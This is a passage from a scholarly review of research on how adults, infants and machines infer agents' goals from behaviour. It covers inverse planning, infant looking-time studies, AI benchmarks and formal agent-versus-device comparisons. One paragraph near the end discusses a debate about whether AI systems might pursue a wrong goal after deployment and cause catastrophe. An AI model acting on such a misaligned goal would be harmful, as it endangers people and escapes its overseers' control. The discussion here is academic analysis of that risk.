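Schachner and Carey explain this by the same trade-off between fit and simplicity that governs subgoals. Any movement can be explained perfectly by the goal of making that movement. But there are so many possible movement goals that each has a tiny prior, so people should infer one only when the action is clearly deliberate and no outside goal explains it. This accounts for the dancer who spins across the stage, whose movement is perfectly efficient if the goal is to spin.

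But such a goal predicts little except that the same behaviour will continue. A fixed routine predicts that too, so these experiments can't show whether people thought Tim wanted to perform the pattern or was just running through it. One could find out by asking people what he would do if somebody put a crate in his path. If they think he wants to perform the pattern, they should expect him to move to where there is room.

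### Habits

Suppose a woman drives to her old office on the Monday after her firm has moved. Most of us would say that she drove there out of habit. An observer who assumes that she planned the trip has to find a reason for it, perhaps that she left something behind or did not know about the move.

None of Baker and colleagues' four versions can produce that answer, because each contains a planner. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) see this as a startling gap in the standard account. People often act out of habit, which depends on what was rewarded in the past and requires no plan for getting something now. An observer who explains all behaviour by planning will therefore often be wrong. Gershman and colleagues ran a series of studies to test whether people also have an intuitive theory of habit, and when they apply it.

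*People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* cites their work among the evidence that people are sensitive to the difference between following a habit or script and working out a plan from a goal. A habit or script is more like a look-up table, which pairs each situation with a response. The paper's own participants saw both what an agent did and the operations that produced it, and both affected their opinion of the agent.

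Outside such an experiment, an observer rarely sees the operations, and while circumstances stay the same, a habit formed in pursuit of a goal looks just like the pursuit of that goal. Baker and colleagues' maze experiments do not show whether people distinguish the two, because participants could not answer that an alien was going somewhere out of habit.

### Mistaken beliefs and limited foresight

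A person may also take a strange route because she is missing information. Baker and colleagues tested their 2017 model on the example of the student looking for a food truck. Participants judged both which truck he wanted and what he believed was parked out of sight.

Researchers had to write out the campus, the trucks and the student's possible beliefs by hand for the model. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to do this from the instructions and pictures, then ran the inverse planning in a separate program. On the 78 food-truck animations, the combined system's answers correlated with people's average judgements at 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. When the same language model answered the questions directly, the correlations were 0.01 and 0.23. The study kept the planning assumptions unchanged and automated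 only the description of the situation, so the result supports those assumptions but doesn't test them against a rival theory.

Other mistakes come from planning too little. The softmax rule treats errors as independent, so an agent that takes a wrong step will probably correct it with the next one, but people can walk all the way to the wrong door. *Online Bayesian goal inference for boundedly rational planning agents* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2020) models an agent that searches for a plan for a limited time, acts on what it has found and then searches again. This agent can follow a short-sighted plan quite consistently until it gets stuck and has to turn back. An observer who allows for this can infer the goal from a failed attempt, whereas one who assumes optimal planning would conclude that the agent had a different goal.

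Alanqary and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to agents who confuse one goal with another or slip while carrying out a good plan, and found that allowing for such mistakes brought the model's inferences closer to people's.

Much of this work uses a game called Doors, Keys and Gems, in which a player has to collect keys to unlock the doors between her and one of several gems. Collecting a key is a subgoal the rules require, so an observer has to infer which gem the player wants. Ying and colleagues collected new judgements for five versions of the game, from 20 people per version. In one animation, the player walks up a few squares and turns right towards a blue key. If each key opens only one door, people think she wants gem B, because she would have fetched nearer keys for any of the others. If keys can be reused, the blue key is enough to reach either A or B, and people rate the two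 about equally likely.

Here a single sentence in the rules changed what an identical movement meant. Across the five versions, the model's answers had correlations of 0.74 to 0.79 with people's. One half of the participants agreed with the other half about as well (0.73 to 0.80), so there is little room for a better model on these animations.

People risk nothing by giving a rating. For *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying and colleagues recruited 222 people to play a treasure hunt for a cash bonus. Watching another player had a cost, though a lower one than exploring. The other player knew which wizard held a useful amulet, but might have been seeking a different treasure. A model that inferred her goal and weighed what her next steps would reveal against the cost of watching predicted how long people watched (r = 0.83).

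In one map, for example, people watched for about three steps, until the other player changed direction and showed which wizard they were heading for. With two more wizards on the map, the same change of direction was less conclusive, and people watched for seven steps. People tended to watch slightly longer than the model did. Ying and colleagues suggest that people were allowing for the chance that the other player's last step was a mistake.

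An observer who must infer an agent's foresight as well as its goal has more ways to be wrong. An agent that passes up a large reward may not want it, or may not have looked far enough ahead to see it. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, studied this problem with simulated agents that differed in how many steps ahead they planned and how much they could remember. Some environments made these differences visible in behaviour, while others left them ambiguous, and no single environment was best for every purpose.

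### Hands, blocks and gravity

A dot on a grid has no body, and the effort of its movement depends only on distance. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to people rearranging toy blocks. Participants saw photographs of five coloured blocks with one or two hands taking hold of them. In some trials they judged which of two final arrangements the person was aiming for. In others they saw the final arrangement and judged which of two first moves had led to it.

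The model plans at three levels. It chooses which block to pick up or put down, works out how the arms have to move, and simulates what the other blocks will do under gravity. Plans whose movements involve less kinetic energy count as more efficient. Pulling a block out from under two others is efficient if the blocks above then drop into the right places, though it may look clumsy.

The model's preferences correlated with people's at 0.88, pooled over both kinds of trial. A version without gravity did significantly worse, as did simple rules such as preferring the arrangement that leaves the blocks the least distance to travel. People also took longer to answer when the model gave the two options more similar scores (r = −0.54).

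In a second experiment, Shah and colleagues had 60 people judge whether someone had used one hand or two, and these judgements had a correlation of 0.93 with the model's. In a third, another 60 people judged how hard it would be to cross a row of platforms, and the correlation was 0.91. Light wooden platforms were harder to cross than heavy stone ones, according to both people and the model.

These are good results for a much richer setting, but the correlation of 0.88 rests on 17 distinct problems, which participants saw in more than one colour scheme. With 17 data points, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.96. Shah and colleagues also kept only 60 of the 83 people in that experiment, excluding those who contradicted themselves on recoloured copies of the same problem. They had announced this rule in advance, and it is a reasonable check on attention,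 but it may also have removed people who found the problems hard.

The experiments are better evidence about people's use of physics than about how they measure effort. Shah and colleagues tried other measures of effort, including the number of steps in the plan, and the model still beat its rivals with each of them. Kinetic energy did at least as well as any other measure, but this is weak evidence that people have it in mind when they judge an action to be efficient.

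### What participants knew before they started

Baker and colleagues left open whether their results would hold outside the laboratory, and later studies have mostly used small worlds with few objects and explicit rules. The models also had information that participants did not. Baker and colleagues gave theirs the penalty for every move, and assumed that people would supply something similar from experience.

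In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers had already listed the possible goals. The maze participants chose between A, B and C, and the people who watched the block-builder chose between two arrangements. In everyday life, most of the difficulty of inferring a goal is in thinking of the right one, because an observer cannot run a planner for everything a person might want.

In *Infinite ends from finite samples* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had people guess which word someone was spelling with lettered blocks. Their model proposes a few words based on the letters already in place, then uses inverse planning to discard those that would make the speller's moves irrational. It matched people's guesses better than a model that considered every word on a list of hundreds, partly because both it and the people were misled when the first letters suggested the wrong word. If people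 generally find goals this way, they can only infer goals that something in the scene brings to mind.

Baker and colleagues told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens and, in the first experiment, that each one was moving towards a goal. They then scaled the ratings of A, B and C to add up to one, so no combination of answers could mean that the dot had no goal. In the two-dot experiment, participants could answer "can't tell", but the researchers scored this as halfway between approaching and avoiding.

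Adults might have seen the dots as agents even without the story. Baker and colleagues cite evidence that people find it hard to describe such displays in purely physical terms, even when asked to. But their results concern how people choose between goals once they have accepted that there is one. The participants never had to judge whether a goal was an apt description in the first place.

Schachner and Carey's second experiment came closest to raising this question. Thirty people saw Tim fast asleep while a machine lifted and pushed him along his usual path. All of them said he did not intend to move that way. None named the movements as his intention, whereas 14 of the 30 people who saw him move by himself did. Yet the experimenters still asked what his intention was, and 27 of the 30 answered that it was to sleep. The machine was also in full view, so the experiment does not show what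 people would have concluded if they had seen only the movement and had to decide for themselves whether a machine was behind it.

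## Whether infants treat agents as consistent utility maximizers

Adults who watched dots move through mazes expected them to take short paths, and used a detour to work out which of several goals a dot had. Infants expect an agent to reach one goal efficiently, but they may not expect it to compare several goals and choose the best.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues proposed in 2016 that people, including young children, do expect this. On their account, people interpret behaviour with a naive utility calculus, which assumes that others act to maximize reward minus cost:

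U(action, goal) = R(goal) − C(action)

Suppose a triangle is worth 5 to an agent and takes 3 units of effort to reach, while a square is worth 1 and takes 2. The net utilities are 2 and −1, so the agent should go to the triangle although the square is cheaper. An observer who doesn't know the rewards and costs can infer them by running the calculation backwards, as in inverse planning:

P(rewards, costs | action) ∝ P(action | rewards, costs) × P(rewards, costs)

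The principle of efficient action is a special case of this calculus. If there is only one goal, its reward is the same whichever way the agent goes, so the best action is the one that takes the least effort. The calculus makes further predictions only when the agent has a choice of goals or can decide that a goal is not worth the effort. For example, if someone takes a cracker over a cookie when both are equally close, but takes the cookie when it is closer, five-year-olds infer that the person prefers crackers, though not enough to go farther for one.

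### Effort as a sign of value

If infants use the same calculus, they should take an agent's effort as a sign of how much it values a goal. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested this with 80 ten-month-olds in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*. In the first of three experiments, an animated character set off towards one of two other characters, and a barrier fell in its path. To reach one target, it jumped a low barrier but turned back at a medium one. To reach the other, it jumped the medium barrier but turned back at a tall one.

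If, for illustration, the three barriers take 2, 4 and 6 units of effort to cross, the first target must be worth between 2 and 4 units to the agent, and the second between 4 and 6. In the test, the agent stood between the two targets on level ground and went to one of them. The infants looked longer when it chose the target it had made less effort to reach.

| What was in the way | Infants | What made the harder action different | Chose the target it had worked less for | Chose the target it had worked more for |
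|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | A higher, longer and faster jump | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
| Ramps | 24 | A steeper climb to a greater height | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
| Gaps | 32 | A longer and faster jump | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |
| All three | 80 | | 26.99 seconds | 21.64 seconds |

The agent had reached both targets equally often, so the infants could not have based their expectation on which target it reached more often. The ramps controlled for the length and speed of the movement, and in the experiment with gaps, all jumps had the same height. All jumps took the same time, whatever their size. An infant who relied on only one of these features would therefore have failed at least one experiment.

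Liu and Ullman's group concluded that infants have an abstract notion of cost, but left open whether that cost is effort, which infants might know from their own exertions, or physical force. In the last experiment it could also be danger, because the infants had first watched a ball roll off the edge of each gap and shatter.

The researchers also compared computational models of what infants might be doing. Some models tracked only costs, some only rewards, and others relied on particular cues to effort or value. Each could explain some findings, but only the model with abstract costs and rewards explained all three experiments together with earlier ones on efficiency and choice. This supports one system over a collection of separate rules. The evidence is less decisive than a successful prediction, since the results were already known, and it depends on which rival models the researchers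 included.

Infants could also have worked out the agent's preference without knowing that a tall barrier takes more effort than a low one. The agent overcame the medium obstacle for one target and refused to for the other, so comparing just those two events would have been enough.

### Predicting a choice

An observer with a full utility calculus should also be able to predict an agent's choice from the rewards and costs involved. Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?*, again with ten-month-olds, 24 in each of three experiments.

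In the first, an agent repeatedly went to a banana instead of a strawberry, or the other way round. It then had a choice between one piece of its usual fruit and three. Infants looked longer when it went for three pieces (19.3 seconds) than when it went for one (15.0 seconds), even though infants of this age crawl towards the larger of two amounts of crackers themselves and so might expect an agent to want more too. The difference narrowly missed significance in a standard test (p = 0.058), but its direction was the opposite of what the utility calculus predicts. Perhaps three pieces together were new to the infants, or perhaps infants do not assume that more of a good thing is better.

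The other two experiments varied the cost. The agent jumped a low wall to get a banana on one side and a high wall to get one on the other. When both bananas were present, infants who treat agents as consistent utility maximizers should expect the agent to choose the one behind the low wall. The infants looked slightly longer at the high jump in the first version (29.9 against 27.1 seconds) and at the low jump in a repeat without sound effects (25.5 against 21.0 seconds). Neither difference was significant, and the pooled data showed no effect. But by the power calculation used earlier for small samples, 48 infants would give only about a 50% chance of detecting an average-sized effect.

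Schlingloff and colleagues point out that infants may have made sense of the harder choice by inferring that the banana behind the high wall might be especially good, since the agent had been willing to jump for it. Suppose jumping the low wall lowers the agent's utility by 2 and jumping the high wall lowers it by 6, and an infant considers every reward from 0 to 10 equally likely. After seeing the agent jump both walls, she should expect average rewards of 6 and 8, which leave net utilities of 4 and 2. The low wall is still the better choice, but by 2 units instead of the 4 she would expect if the bananas were equally good. So an infant who applied the calculus to each banana separately would expect the agent to choose the low wall, but less strongly than the experimenters had assumed.

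Their other explanation is more damaging to the calculus. Infants may judge whether an action is an efficient way to reach *this* banana without comparing it with what the agent could have had instead. This would also change the usual reading of Woodward's two-toy experiment. Infants who expect the hand to return to the same toy may have registered that toy as the goal and ignored the other one.

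Some evidence counts against this. Infants who have seen an agent approach the only object present do not expect the agent to choose that object over a new one. They seem to expect a preference only after seeing the agent pass something up. And in a study by Mou and colleagues, 16-month-olds who saw an agent choose A over B and B over C expected it to choose A over C, which requires something like a ranking.

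The same group tried again with older infants and a different measure. In *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached*, Schlingloff-Nemecz, Csibra and colleagues (2024) showed 48 infants aged 14 to 16 months a video of an agent and two identical balls, each behind its own open door. One ball was more than twice as far away as the other. The video froze as the agent set off, and an eye tracker recorded where the infants looked. Of the time they spent looking at either ball, 60.6% was spent on the nearer one.

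Infants might look at whatever is nearest to an agent, so the researchers also showed the scene without the balls. Here 53.5% of the looking went to the nearer door, which was not reliably different from half. But this figure also did not reliably differ from the one with the balls present. The Bayes factor for that comparison was 0.8, meaning that the data were about equally probable whether or not there was a difference. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues also acknowledge that infants may have searched for a ball near the agent and stopped at the first one they found. They suggest testing this by placing the nearest ball where it takes the most effort to reach.

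An earlier experiment by Scott and Baillargeon (2013) provides better support: 16-month-olds expected a person to choose whichever of two identical objects took fewer steps to get. The expectation that agents choose the goal that requires less effort may therefore emerge in the second year. But the studies differ in method as well as age, so the 16-month-olds' success does not establish that ten-month-olds lack this expectation. Predicting what an agent is about to do may also be easier than judging a finished action against an alternative that never happened.

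### Costs to somebody else

The calculus defines helping as acting to increase another agent's utility. The helper's reward then depends on what the other agent gains or saves, so an observer has to calculate the other agent's utility as part of calculating the helper's. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025) tested whether 12-month-olds understand helping this way.

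The infants watched a yellow circle take a long route to a strawberry when the circle was alone, and a short route when a green square removed an obstacle for it. Three groups of 24 infants then saw different test events.

| What changed in the test | Looking time when the action fitted the expectation | Looking time when it did not | Bayes factor for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square opened a short or a long route for the circle | 17.8 seconds | 20.8 seconds | 0.54 |
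| The square removed an obstacle that was or was not in the circle's way | 16.4 seconds | 15.9 seconds | 0.11 |
| The circle took the direct route or an unnecessary detour | 10.0 seconds | 17.3 seconds | 323.59 |

The last group shows that the infants could follow the display and understood the circle's goal. They strongly expected the circle to act efficiently, yet infants of the same age showed no sign of expecting the square to save it effort. Infants this age may still be able to weigh costs against rewards, since tracking two agents' utilities is harder than tracking one agent's.

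Even three-year-olds had some difficulty. When 64 of them were asked which of two characters had helped a third, they picked the one who had shortened its path in 61% of trials when the other character had done something irrelevant, and in 64% when the other had hindered it. When the children could remove an obstacle themselves, they chose the shorter route for the character at about chance level. Either choice would have let the character get an apple, so they may have thought both were helpful.

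### Goals that conflict

A utility maximizer should also be consistent, at least in the sense of not working against itself. In *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction*, Mascaro and Kovács (2026) tested whether nine-month-olds expect this. The infants watched a film of two gloved hands resting on a table, with a screen hiding whether they belonged to one person or two. One hand collected three toy blocks and reached for a fourth, but the other hand grabbed its wrist. The screen then rose to reveal either one person or two. In a baseline version, the researchers had edited out the fourth block, so the hand was reaching for nothing in particular when the other stopped it.

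In the first experiment, with 16 infants in each group, the baseline group looked longer at two people (15.0 seconds) than at one (11.2 seconds), presumably because there was more to see. The group that saw the conflict looked at both for about the same time (10.4 and 10.8 seconds). The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.044).

Because infants are generally drawn to two people, the second experiment always revealed only one. Thirty-two infants looked at her for 14.6 seconds after a conflict and 9.7 seconds after the baseline film. The extra block did not explain the difference, since they had looked equally long at the two closing scenes before they saw the hands act. However, the effect appeared only in infants who saw the conflict first. The others had already found one person behind the screen after the baseline film and may have expected to find her there again.

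These infants seem to assume that a person won't try to get something while also preventing herself from getting it. Mascaro and Kovács also tested communication, with 40 infants aged 15 months. When one person pointed to a box, then said "Oh!" and pointed to another, 27 of them searched the second box first. When a different person made the second gesture, only 16 did. The infants apparently took the second gesture as a correction when the same person made it, and as a disagreement when someone else did.

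An agent whose preferences are coherent at any one moment may still change them later, and it is less clear whether infants expect preferences to stay the same over time. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, by Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), includes an experiment in which a puppet returned a bear's lost ball four times and then ran off with it, or did the reverse. Looking times rose from 9.6 to 11.1 seconds when the puppet switched, but the increase was not significantly larger than for a puppet that went on as before (10.2 to 10.4 seconds). The evidence is mixed, since other studies have found that infants expect helpers to go on helping, but this result does not support the idea that infants assign an agent fixed values and are surprised when it departs from them.

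### Infants and machines on the same displays

Most of these experiments use different displays, so it is hard to tell whether infants failed because of the question or the film. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi and colleagues, 2021) puts several questions into one format that can also test machines. An observer watches eight short films, seen from above, of a shape moving around a grid, and then sees an expected or an unexpected ending. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) gave six such tasks to 11-month-olds over video calls, with 47 to 49 infants per task.

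| What the unexpected ending showed | Did infants look longer at it? |
|---|---|
| The agent goes to a new object after the two objects swap places | Yes (p = 0.049) |
| An efficient agent keeps taking its old detour when nothing is in the way | Yes (p = 0.008) |
| An inefficient agent remains inefficient in a new layout | No clear difference (p = 0.119) |
| The familiar agent, instead of a new one, switches to another object | No, if anything the reverse (p = 0.071) |
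| The agent switches objects although it can still reach its usual one | No difference (p = 0.891) |
| The agent fetches a key it does not need | No difference (p = 0.853) |

The two successes concern a single agent with a single goal. The task with an unreachable object comes closest to testing whether infants attribute a ranking of preferences, since an agent that can't have its first choice should settle for its second. The infants showed no expectation in this task. Stojnić and colleagues suggest less interesting reasons for several failures. The obstacles had moved between the films and the ending, so infants may have thought the agent was in a new place. They may also not have understood what the key was for.

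The researchers compared the infants with three neural networks trained on thousands of similar films. They measured a network's surprise by its largest error in predicting the next action or frame. All three had larger errors when an efficient agent became inefficient, but none had learned that agents pursue objects. One instead predicted that the agent would return to the same place. An imaginary observer who was never surprised would have matched the infants' overall pattern of results more closely than the networks did.

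Later systems did much better. *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, by Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2023), introduced IRENE, a network that receives a list of the objects and their positions instead of raw video. The paper compares it with a video transformer from 2022. A Bayesian planner performed best in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, by Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022). The scores below are the percentages of pairs in which the system rated the unexpected ending as more surprising, so guessing would score 50%.

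| Task on the full benchmark | Original video network | Video transformer | IRENE | Bayesian planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent keeps its preferred object | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| Preferences belong to particular agents | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| An agent switches only if its object is out of reach | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Agents act efficiently | 83.1 | 77.1 | 94.7 | 96.0 |
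| Agents use tools only when they need them | 79.9 | 84.7 | 71.5 | 98.5 |

The planner was given exact positions and rules of movement, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tuned its measure of surprise on artificial examples. Bortoletto and colleagues left the planner out of their comparison partly because of this tuning. Scores on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark also measure agreement with its designers, not with infants. The planner did better by this standard than infants, who showed a reliable expectation on only two of the six tasks.

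*AGENT* (2021), a benchmark by Shu and colleagues, does include trade-offs between cost and reward. A Bayesian planner again outperformed a neural network, especially on situations unlike those in training, but the planner needed an accurate reconstruction of the scene.

General-purpose AI models can now interpret simple goal-directed films without special training. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed nine leading models a standard set of films of animated triangles. The models described goal-directed movement much as typical adults do, but they ascribed less intention than adults do in the films where one triangle acts on the other's thoughts or feelings.

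The Bayesian planner gets nearly every item on the infant benchmark right without weighing reward against effort. In that model, an agent chooses among the goals it can reach according to fixed preferences, and effort affects only its route. Infants could therefore do well on these tasks by expecting agents to move efficiently and remembering what each one went for before.

Most of what infants have shown in their first year requires only an expectation that an agent pursues one goal efficiently, which many experiments with hands, balls and boxes support. The evidence that infants under one also weigh the value of a goal against the effort of reaching it, on a common scale, comes mainly from Liu and Ullman's work with 80 ten-month-olds. Infants of the same age failed to predict an agent's choice when Schlingloff's group tested them. The evidence that infants compare goals is stronger by 16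 months, but still comes from a few studies. In its simplest form, then, attributing a goal to an agent does not involve assuming that the agent has ranked the alternatives or will have the same goal later.

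## When a goal description beats a mechanical one, and what behaviour cannot settle

An observer who uses inverse planning assumes that she is watching an agent, so she would find a goal even for a ball rolling along a groove. To learn whether a goal-based description is apt, she has to compare it with one without a goal.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a way to compare goal and mechanical descriptions. It covers any system that receives an input and returns an output at each step, such as a robot that senses a wall and turns. A device description maps inputs and the history so far to outputs. An agent description specifies what the system is trying to maximize, and a planner works out the outputs from that. Both descriptions assign a probability to everything the system might do, so an observer can check which one made its actual behaviour more probable.

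### Agents against devices

The observer doesn't know which device she might be watching, so she averages over many:

P(behaviour | device) = sum over devices of [prior of the device × P(behaviour | that device)]

In the ideal version, the devices are all possible computer programs, and a program L bits long has a prior of 2^−L. Each extra bit halves the prior, so a program ten bits longer than another starts out about a thousand times less probable.

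She does the same for agents, averaging over goals:

P(behaviour | agent) = sum over goals of [prior of the goal × P(behaviour | planner with that goal)]

This planner makes cruder mistakes than the softmax planner. It takes one of the best actions most of the time and otherwise picks at random among the rest, however bad they are. Orseau and colleagues average over all possible error rates, so the observer doesn't need to know the agent's error rate.

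If she considers agents and devices equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

A description is therefore good if it is short and fits the behaviour closely. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves its path unexplained. For a thermostat, "switch on the heating below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short, so it makes little difference which one the observer uses.

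AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, includes a network that plays at a high level by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. A goal description can therefore be simpler for an observer than a mechanical one, even when the system does no planning. This doesn't settle what happens inside the system.

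### The test cases

Orseau and colleagues tested this with a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The devices chose each move from only the previous move and what was in the square directly ahead. These inputs have 24 combinations, which still allow over 10^14 different routines.

The scores below are negative logarithms of the probability that each description gave to the triangle's path. Lower is better, and a difference of 2.3 corresponds to a tenfold difference in probability.

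| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Which description won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device, by over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent, by about 100,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent, by about 700 trillion to 1 |
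| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

These verdicts mostly agree with common sense, but several depend on choices that Orseau and colleagues made beforehand. For the triangle that changed course, they used a version of the model in which agents can switch goals, with a switch becoming less likely as the path goes on. With a fixed goal, the agent description would have scored 92.1, worse than the device description.

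For the random path, the formula gives a 92% probability that the triangle was a device, but giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.6, which is better than either description. The observer can't conclude that both descriptions fit poorly, because she has to divide all her probability between agents and devices.

The device description also beat the agent description easily when the triangle followed the walls. Orseau and colleagues remark that "turn right at a wall" describes everything the triangle does, though one might be tempted to say that it wants to avoid walls. But avoiding walls was not among the four goals, so the comparison did not test that explanation. The device descriptions were limited too, because none of the devices could detect a balloon from a distance. A device that could do so and followed the rule "turn towards magenta"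 might have been a serious rival to the agent description when the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon.

### How the choice of rivals changes the verdict

A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows how much the conclusion depends on which rival explanations are considered. A system can move left or right and moves right ten times in a row. If it moves at random, the probability of this is 1/1024.

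Now suppose it is an agent with one of 16 equally likely goals, and that it makes the correct move for its goal 95% of the time. Only one of the goals, reaching an object at the right-hand end, calls for ten moves to the right. The probability of the behaviour is then 1/16 × 0.95^10, or about 0.037, which is about 38 times its probability under the mechanical description.

The observer has so far compared the goal only with random motion. Suppose she also considers a device that follows the rule "always go right", gives it a prior of 0.02 among devices, and assumes it too makes the correct move 95% of the time. The behaviour has not changed, but its probability under the device description rises to 0.98/1024 + 0.02 × 0.95^10, or about 0.013, and the agent's lead falls to about 3 to 1. If she had given the rule a prior of 1/16, the same as each goal, the two descriptions would have come out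 almost even for the same behaviour.

Watching for longer doesn't help if nothing else changes. A hundred moves to the right rule out random motion, but the odds in favour of the agent description are still about 3 to 1, because the rule and the goal predict each move equally well. Moving the object to the left-hand end helps far more. If the system made ten moves to the right before the change and makes ten to the left after it, the odds rise to about 24,000 to 1.

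Even this lead would shrink if the observer added the rule "go towards the object". To distinguish that rule from a goal, she would have to put an obstacle in the way, as the experimenters did in the infant studies.

### Weak points of the comparison

A prior based on length limits how far an agent description can beat a device description. A computer program can contain a planner, so anyone can turn an agent description into a device description by adding the planner's code to the goal. The code is the same length whatever the goal is. If it took 20 bits, which is unrealistically few, the agent description could never beat the device description by more than about a million to one.

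Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest a prior that also penalizes computing time, since a device that has to run a planner is slow. But this prior doesn't penalize agents for the time they spend planning, so almost anything might look like an agent. To compensate, they propose squaring the prior of each goal, for example from 1/1000 to 1/1,000,000. This may work, but it is hard to see why squaring is the right correction, and it penalizes natural goals along with contrived ones.

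The devices in the experiments are also not really mechanisms, because a rule such as "turn right at a wall" is closer to what Dennett would call a design than to a physical description. The grid experiments therefore compare goals with habits, which is useful but narrower than the comparison the paper claims to make.

Like the softmax planner, this one makes only independent, random mistakes. An observer who relies on it will therefore underestimate how goal-directed a weak chess player is when he loses to a grandmaster by repeatedly overlooking the same kind of threat.

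Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* by jbkjr (2021), a post that recommends Dennett's approach for thinking about AI. Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe predict that a system will do something new after deployment because it has the wrong goal. If having a goal just means that observers can reliably predict the system by treating it as a rational agent, their evidence that it has a goal comes from situations in which no catastrophe occurred. Shah asked why the predictions should still hold in a situation where they imply human extinction. He argued that justifying them there requires other evidence or reasoning, such as details of how the system works, an extrapolation of trends or an analysis of what kinds of solution its training favours.

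jbkjr replied that an observer can require her description to work in new situations too. To build such a description, she will have to make assumptions about the system's inner workings, but the intentional stance still explains what people mean by an agent. Shah agreed, so little remained in dispute.

A mechanical description such as "always go right" has the same problem, since it is reliable only if the system keeps behaving as before. But goal descriptions have more definite implications for unfamiliar situations, so people who rely on them are more likely to extrapolate far beyond what they have seen.

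### A goal for every behaviour

One could object that comparing goal descriptions with mechanical ones is unfair, because an observer can always invent a goal that fits the behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) formalise this objection in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. In their setup, a theorist knows a system's whole policy, meaning what it would do after any possible sequence of inputs. She then looks for an imaginary environment in which this policy would be the best one. The environment responds to the system's actions and sometimes registers a success, which the system cannot observe. The system's supposed goal is to maximise the chance of at least one success.

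The imaginary environment, which McGregor and colleagues call a teleo-environment, represents what the system supposedly believes about the world and wants. The theorist may attribute those beliefs and that goal to the system if no policy would do better in that environment than the system's own. The environment need not resemble the real one, since the system's beliefs might be false.

McGregor and colleagues report that every system has at least one such interpretation, and that for every deterministic policy there is a teleo-environment in which it is the single best policy. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). The construction uses a world in which any departure from what the system actually does makes success impossible. A system that believed it lived in such a world would behave exactly as this one does. Dennett's lectern, which supposedly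 stays put because it wants to, is an example.

A policy that involves chance cannot be the only best one, because it amounts to a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal, each of them does equally well.

The result challenges any test that looks for behaviour only agents show, and McGregor and colleagues mention Orseau's approach in this context. But it does not refute that approach, because a prior that favours short descriptions gives hardly any weight to such contrived goals. The approach has to rely on the prior to discount them, because the goal fits the behaviour perfectly in every case.

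McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can show which interpretations are consistent but cannot rank them. They suspect that a ranking will have to account for limits on what a system can compute or remember.

The framework is more informative about how goals and beliefs depend on each other. In a version of one of its examples, a player presses a button and has a 90% chance of winning at once and entering room X. Otherwise she enters room Y. The rooms look the same, and she gets no sign of whether she has won. The left-hand door leads to a second win if she is in room X, and the right-hand door leads to her first if she is in room Y.

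If the player only cares about winning at least once, she should take the right-hand door. Her choice matters only if she hasn't won yet, so she can ignore the likelier room. An observer who thinks she wants to win as often as possible will wrongly conclude from this choice that she believes she is in room Y. The same choice is evidence for different beliefs, depending on her goal.

This work extends an earlier paper by Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), which applied a similar idea to a system's internal states. An interpretation assigns beliefs about the world to each internal state. It is consistent if, whenever the system receives new information, the beliefs assigned to its new state are the previous beliefs updated by Bayes' rule. As McGregor and colleagues summarize the results, the conditions for a consistent interpretation are fairly weak, and a system that has one has others too.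 Looking inside a system therefore does not automatically settle what it believes, because the observer still has to choose an interpretation.

### Preferences and mistakes

Even an observer who is sure she is watching an agent may not be able to tell from its behaviour what it wants. Many rewards can make the same behaviour optimal, as Ng and Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

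Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each would not change any choice. If an agent always acts optimally, an observer can remove some of the remaining ambiguity by watching it in many different environments. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao and colleagues offer a way to resolve the ambiguity in problems with entropy regularization, where the agent's best policy includes some randomness.

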